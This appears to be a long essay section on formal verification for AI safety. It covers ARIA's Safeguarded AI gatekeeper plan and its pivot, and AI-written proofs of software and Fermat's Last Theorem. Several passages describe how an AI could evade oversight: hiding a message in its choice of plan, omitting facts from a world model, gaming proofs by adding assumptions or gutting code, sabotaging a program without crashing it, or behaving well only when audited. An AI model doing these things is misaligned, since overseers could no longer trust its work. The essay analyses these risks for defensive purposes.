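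This is a good reply to the demand for exact measurements, but it has limits. On 40 mg, a patient with healthy kidneys never has more than 80 mg in the body, so if the drug works only above 100 mg, the treatment is provably safe but useless. The model also wrongly excludes patients whose kidneys remove only a tenth of the drug, and they would still reach 400 mg. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative. That is too sweeping, since engineers already use cautious models for simple controllers, but nobody can settle by argument how far the method extends.

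A second part of the reply concerns how far ahead a proof must look. The AI can share control with a simpler backup controller. Before each action, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Imagine a car that travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, with an obstacle 70 metres ahead:

1. Another second of driving would leave 50 metres, which is enough, so the AI keeps control.
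2. One more second would leave 30 metres, which is too little, so the backup takes over and brakes. The car stops with 10 metres to spare.

The verifier needs accurate information about how well the car brakes, because on ice the car might need 100 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The verifier doesn't need a model of the AI's route or intentions, or a prediction of the whole journey.

Ammann would add a monitor that checks for such differences between the model and reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks they would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is slightly unfair, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, some of which a monitor can check. But the monitor has to detect the problem in time, and one that measures how fast the car slows down would detect the ice only after braking had begun.

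The reply fully answers the objection about billions of parameters. In the car example, the verifier checks proposed actions, so the size of the network that proposed them doesn't matter.

The verifier must also prevent an AI from hiding a harmful message in an acceptable answer. If 1,024 different plans all satisfy the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. This would work for some mathematical problems, but few practical requests have a single correct answer.

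Ammann also says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. This narrower claim is more credible, but it excludes much of what people use leading models for. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe such closed areas when they argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important.

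### Two ways to make DNA synthesis safe

DNA synthesis is the clearest test of these arguments, because Tegmark and Omohundro used it as an example and both critics attacked it. Dickson thought that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

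Ammann proposes the narrower question of whether any protein of the virus can help it enter a human cell. A program could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and would need to model only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane each time. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the larger defence system built around it is beyond current abilities. The test would also miss toxic substances, which Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for DNA synthesis covers and which can do harm without a virus entering any cell.

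In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro describes a much simpler plan. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the only proof required would be that the machine cannot make anything else. Engineers can specify this property of a machine, but they would also have to protect the hardware from tampering.

Hatfield-Dodds was right that Omohundro's plan moves the problem, but it moves the problem to people who can work on it. The board has to judge the biology, and a clever AI cannot get past the board by finding a fault in the machine's software. The drawback is that nobody can make a new sequence until the board has approved it. The move is worthwhile because a list of approved sequences is much easier to check than a model of the human body.

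### Whether every approach has the same problem

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This helps oversight, as it did with causal diagrams, but the written assumptions aren't necessarily good enough to support a number like one in a million.

The proposal's supporters also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Richens and Everitt's theorems about capable agents give this some support. But defenders need a more complete model than attackers do, because they have to know about every weakness rather than just one.

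Models learned from data may not fill the gap. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that such models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, limits and causes that a safety argument needs. For example, a model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing what would happen if a particular car's sensors began to fail. Pearl made the same distinction between observing and intervening.

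### The gatekeeper plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to trying the approach, as The Next Web reported in *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024). The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would work in three stages:

1. Experts and language models write a world model and a safety specification together, and people review every change.
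2. Other AI systems train a controller for a particular task and search for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker examines the proof, and only a controller that passes goes into use.

Dalrymple cited Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* and proposed that people should design only the modelling language, while AI helped to write the models. He did not want people to describe the world by hand, as Lenat had tried to do with Cyc.

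One sample specification says, in effect, that

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

This is a counterfactual, like the question about the kidney-stone patient, so the answer depends on what the world model assumes.

The first goal was to show that the AI could be more effective and more robust than existing methods in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would lead to a worldwide scientific consensus and then to an agreement to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought competing countries and companies might keep such an agreement if it made the world safe enough within 15 years and gave them more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, because no participant would then gain by breaking it alone.

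### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably fund none of the teams that applied. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping that part of the programme immediately.

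Ammann took over as programme director and published a new plan in May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to tools that AI agents and people can use to write models, specifications and proofs. One reason it gives for the change is faster AI progress. The other is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

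The first target is cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), ARIA offers £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and for an independent team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle gives the builders six weeks, the attackers one, and everyone a final week to review the results and choose the next target. Dalrymple had suggested one candidate, a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA cites HACMS, the American programme that protected a helicopter with verified software, as evidence that the approach can work.

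Cybersecurity also makes the world model much smaller. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", which exploit only a program's behaviour. It excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. It also admits that a specification may be incomplete and that attackers may find routes nobody considered, so it is paying a team to look for them.

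### A failed idea, a missing agreement or help from scaling

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before choosing a team, so nobody built the specialised systems in the original plan or tried the gatekeeper. By the standard used for the older research lines, the proposal has been sidelined rather than refuted.

That work was cancelled on the grounds that scaling was supplying what the programme had meant to build. This explanation is plausible for proof search and for help with writing models, where general-purpose AI has improved rapidly. Here scaling made a formal method easier to use, whereas the usual account is that scaling replaces such methods.

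The programme also gave up on a worldwide agreement, which faster AI cannot explain. A gatekeeper restrains only the systems that pass through it, so the 2024 plan needed developers and governments to accept one even when a rival might not. The new plan doesn't need such an agreement, because a water company can install a verified firewall whatever AI developers decide. But a firewall protects people from only some of the things a dangerous AI might do, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to keep such an AI from acting freely at all.

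ARIA's choice of targets also gives the critics some support. It has started with software, where Dickson's objection is weakest, and left power grids, transport and medical devices for later. Ammann still intends to reach them, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on certifying AI agents and modelling uncertain systems. But no one has yet shown that a proof about a complicated physical system remains reliable in use, so the broader claim is untested.

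Dalrymple, a leading advocate of the idea, is now a technical adviser to the programme, according to ARIA. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he explains why he has turned from formal verification to a different approach to alignment. Neither his earlier confidence nor his change of mind tests the idea.

The May 2026 plan leaves open how far the programme can rely on the AI systems that help it. Ammann assumes that nobody will have to trust them blindly, but concedes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. For example, if a deceptive AI left failing kidneys out of the world model, a proof checker would not detect the omission. A person who knows some medicine would have to read the model and notice it.

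## Software proofs written by AI, and what they leave people to check, 2025–2026

ARIA had bet that general-purpose AI would soon be good at writing proofs, and this happened within a year. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published machine-checked proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's ran to about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody will read proofs that long, as critics of verification complained in 1979, but nobody needs to because a computer checks them. Someone still has to decide what to prove and make sure that the statement fits the real program.

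### Why proof suits language models

A language model can write a convincing argument that contains a mistake, but a proof checker rejects the faulty step and the model can try again. If a model gets a difficult step right one time in ten and its attempts are independent, 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of producing at least one correct version, which the checker will identify.

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI-written proofs would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. From the seL4 figures, he calculated that each line of code had needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He guessed that only a few hundred people worldwide could write such proofs. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs would, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs, and that cheap proofs would change that calculation. AI would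 also increase the demand for proofs, because otherwise people would have to review all the code it writes.

At the time, a specialist still had to guide the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many complex steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" for the proof as a whole. Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years.

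### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. The published proof has 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Formalising it means writing out every step, including those mathematicians consider obvious, in a language a proof checker can read.

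Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform that kept a map of all the theorems still to prove, so each agent could see what to try next. People guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to do first.

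The statement of the theorem, by contrast, fits on a few lines. This is a simplified version:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anyone who knows the notation (ℕ means the whole numbers from 0 up) can check this in a minute. An agent could still cheat by adding an assumption that implies the theorem or by changing what a symbol means, so Anthropic confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

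The agents followed a known argument, a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant for the same task, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*.

Soon afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The 13-million-line proof is unlikely to rely on such a bug, since a tiny proof is enough to exploit it, and Wiles's proof doesn't depend on Lean. The danger is greater when an agent works on a statement nobody has proved and earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its answer.

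### Proofs that a program never crashes

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. The two companies avoided writing specifications by reusing existing tests. Many open-source projects have fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input to the library under test. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the companies turned these harnesses into theorems:

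1. They compile the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
2. Another program combines the result with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. It then generates the statement to prove, which is that no input smaller than 64 MB can cause a crash.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
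4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the new version.

Each proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them, while a fuzz test tries millions or billions. If the harness also checks another property, such as whether a compressed file decompresses to the original, the proof covers that too.

Over a few weeks, Claude completed proofs for 239 harness entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Fuzzing would probably have missed some of them because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One of the bugs was a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику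 для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs about cryptographic code cost a few dollars per line, although the cost varied widely. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took half a day of a specialist's time per line, which would cost hundreds of dollars. The reduction may be about a hundredfold, but this comparison is rough because cryptographic functions are very different from a kernel.

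The guarantee for the "123 verified libraries" holds only under the conditions listed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions and may introduce different errors. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. On 30 October, Leip (2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more common but more complicated type of processor, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

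For libraries that Claude patched, the proofs cover the patched versions, so people using the unpatched versions are no safer until they update. Anthropic is also releasing specifications that Claude could not prove, so the figure of 239 includes only successes.

### A correct proof about a faulty library

A harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, but other programs may call it differently. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library for reading data. Their harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. One can prove that this sequence never crashes.

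Suppose another program opens 64 bytes of data and requests 40 bytes, then another 40. After the first read, 24 bytes remain, so the library should shorten the second request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the total size of 64 and leaves it at 40. It then reads 16 bytes past the end of the data, which might contain secret data. The proof is still correct because the harness never reads twice.

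Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls. They used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries and then checked them by hand. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly, but would be harder to find because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. Their example shows that the gap exists, but not how many of the 123 libraries have a bug of this kind.

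Even a proof covering every permitted use would not rule out errors that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. For example, a medical records program can show one patient's file to another patient without crashing.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose to verify properties that matter more directly to users. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents verified parts of libsignal, the reference software for Signal, a messaging app designed so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. One agent wrote specifications with human guidance, and others searched for proofs. Lean's proof checker accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification.

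The agents proved that an outsider cannot learn the secret that two phones agree on when they first connect, and that messages come from the person they seem to come from. They also proved that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, and cannot read messages sent after the phones switch to new keys.

These proofs came to about 6.5 million lines. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines.

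The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The paper has nine authors. If all nine worked on it full-time, that would be about eight person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. But the four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code itself. The agents marked roughly 1% of the code for closer human review.

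The proofs that cover attackers with ordinary computers assume that nobody can break certain basic cryptographic operations. A separate proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but only for the initial connection. It is a symbolic proof, which assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, so it can reveal that a program uses encryption wrongly but not that the encryption itself is weak.

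The researchers verified a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library or the app. They also left out key generation, so if a fault made the keys easy to guess, an attacker could read the messages even though all the proofs still held.

To test the specification, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the program. The agents then proved that each copy violated one of the security theorems. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers chose them knowing what the specification was supposed to prevent.

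### Programs that pass with almost nothing to prove

A weak specification makes a proof easy. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer states what a piece of code must achieve in lines that begin with "ensures". This program is supposed to find the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
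}
```

It always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The verifier accepts it, because 0 is at least 0. A proper specification would require the list to contain at least one number, and would then need two conditions:

```
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
```

The result must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. The program could return 3 if only the first requirement applied, or a million if only the second did.

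*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written programs come with a real specification. The researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% of 1,640 programs |
| Contains any "ensures" line | 5.3% of accepted programs |
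| Has an "ensures" line that refers to a separately defined specification | 1.9% of accepted programs |

For most of the programs, the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program eventually stops. A developer who saw only the first figure might think that nearly all of them had been proved to do their job.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that this was not a fault in the earlier system, whose instructions to the model included no request for "ensures" lines. The last row is also an inexact measure of quality, since a condition written directly into the code can be good and a separately defined one can be trivial. The programs themselves were mostly sound, and 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests. The experiment therefore shows that "accepted by the verifier" can mean very little, but it doesn't show that language models are unable to write specifications.

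Their own system requires every piece of code to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Translating the code into another language or faulty tests may have caused some of these failures. But weak specifications were common even among programs that worked. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed both the verifier and the tests, but only 535 of them also passed a set of checks that included running the specification on right and wrong answers.

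### What people still have to review

When a model writes the statement as well as the proof, it can make a false claim provable without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The test gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated the claim but added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

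Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but these figures come from other researchers.

A model of a program may not match the program's code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which bore little resemblance to etcd's actual code. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled program itself, so they needed to model only the computer and its operating system.

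In the more successful projects, the agents searching for proofs also could not choose what to prove. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was already in Mathlib, the no-crash statements came automatically from existing tests, and people approved the specifications for Signal. These statements could still be incomplete, but an agent could not make its job easier by weakening them.

The table lists the main parts of the trusted base and some ways to test them.

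| What has to be right | How it can fail | How people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | A program that always returns 0 satisfies it | Try wrong answers, or put old bugs back |
| The assumed use | The library fails when a program reads twice | Allow every permitted sequence of calls |
| The model of the program or computer | It leaves out something the real one does | Run both on the same inputs and compare |
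| The cryptographic assumptions | Someone breaks the encryption | Have cryptographers keep attacking it |
| The proof checker and the software around it | Lean displays a bogus proof as correct | Use a second checker that other people wrote |

Comparing a formal model with the real software it describes can be quick. In the same project as the no-crash proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known special cases.

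Testing can also find faults that a proof didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the ordinary code that Lean programs need to run.

### How AI can help without marking its own work

People won't have time to read thousands of trusted lines for every program, so AI will have to help review them too. Asking a model whether a specification is right is a weak check. Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

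AI is more useful as a reviewer when people can confirm what it reports. Suppose a second model reports that a program returning 0 satisfies the specification for "largest number". Anyone can check this, so it doesn't matter whether the model is trustworthy. But if the model reports finding nothing wrong, people have to rely on its ability and honesty.

One way to measure how reliably a model finds faults is to plant some. If it finds 15 of 20 planted faults, it probably misses some real ones too. A model that recognises the planted faults as a test might look harder for them than for others, so they need to resemble real mistakes. Using models from different developers also helps, although models trained on similar text may misread a requirement in the same way.

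### Kleppmann's forecast after a year

Kleppmann was right that proofs would become much cheaper, and full automation of the search for proofs came sooner than he expected. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that AI has already made verification mainstream, citing new companies and interest from leading developers. Verification does get mainstream attention, but the largest projects still come from AI companies and specialists, and most software has no proofs.

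Kleppmann also correctly expected that defining the specification would become the main difficulty, but he was too optimistic about two things. The Lean bug shows that an invalid proof can get past a checker, which he thought was virtually impossible. He also called the risk of losing something in translation between ordinary and formal language manageable. That may eventually prove true, but translations that are faithful only 60.5% of the time are a poor basis for his hope that people could stop looking at AI-written code altogether.

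### A trustworthy program from an untrusted author

A model that tried to plant a memory error in a library could not hide it in code with a correct proof of memory safety, so people can use that code without trusting the model.

This protection covers only what the specification states. An accounting library could send every thousandth payment to the wrong account without ever crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not expose the sabotage. Much of what people ask AI for, such as advice or a research plan, has no specification.

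A proof about a program also gives no information about what the model that wrote it will do next. A model that wrote a flawless library might still leak a company's secrets when given access to the company's email. Alignment depends on what a model tends to do in many situations, including untested ones. As with honesty, nobody can yet state this property precisely enough to prove it.

Anthropic and Theorem had to deal with this difference in their project. An agent rewarded for proving that a library never crashes could make the proof easy by rewriting the library to do nothing. According to Lim and colleagues, the companies therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and recorded every patch for auditing. These measures make cheating harder and easier to catch. But if an audit finds no cheating, people still don't know whether the agent wasn't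 inclined to cheat or behaved well only because it expected an audit.
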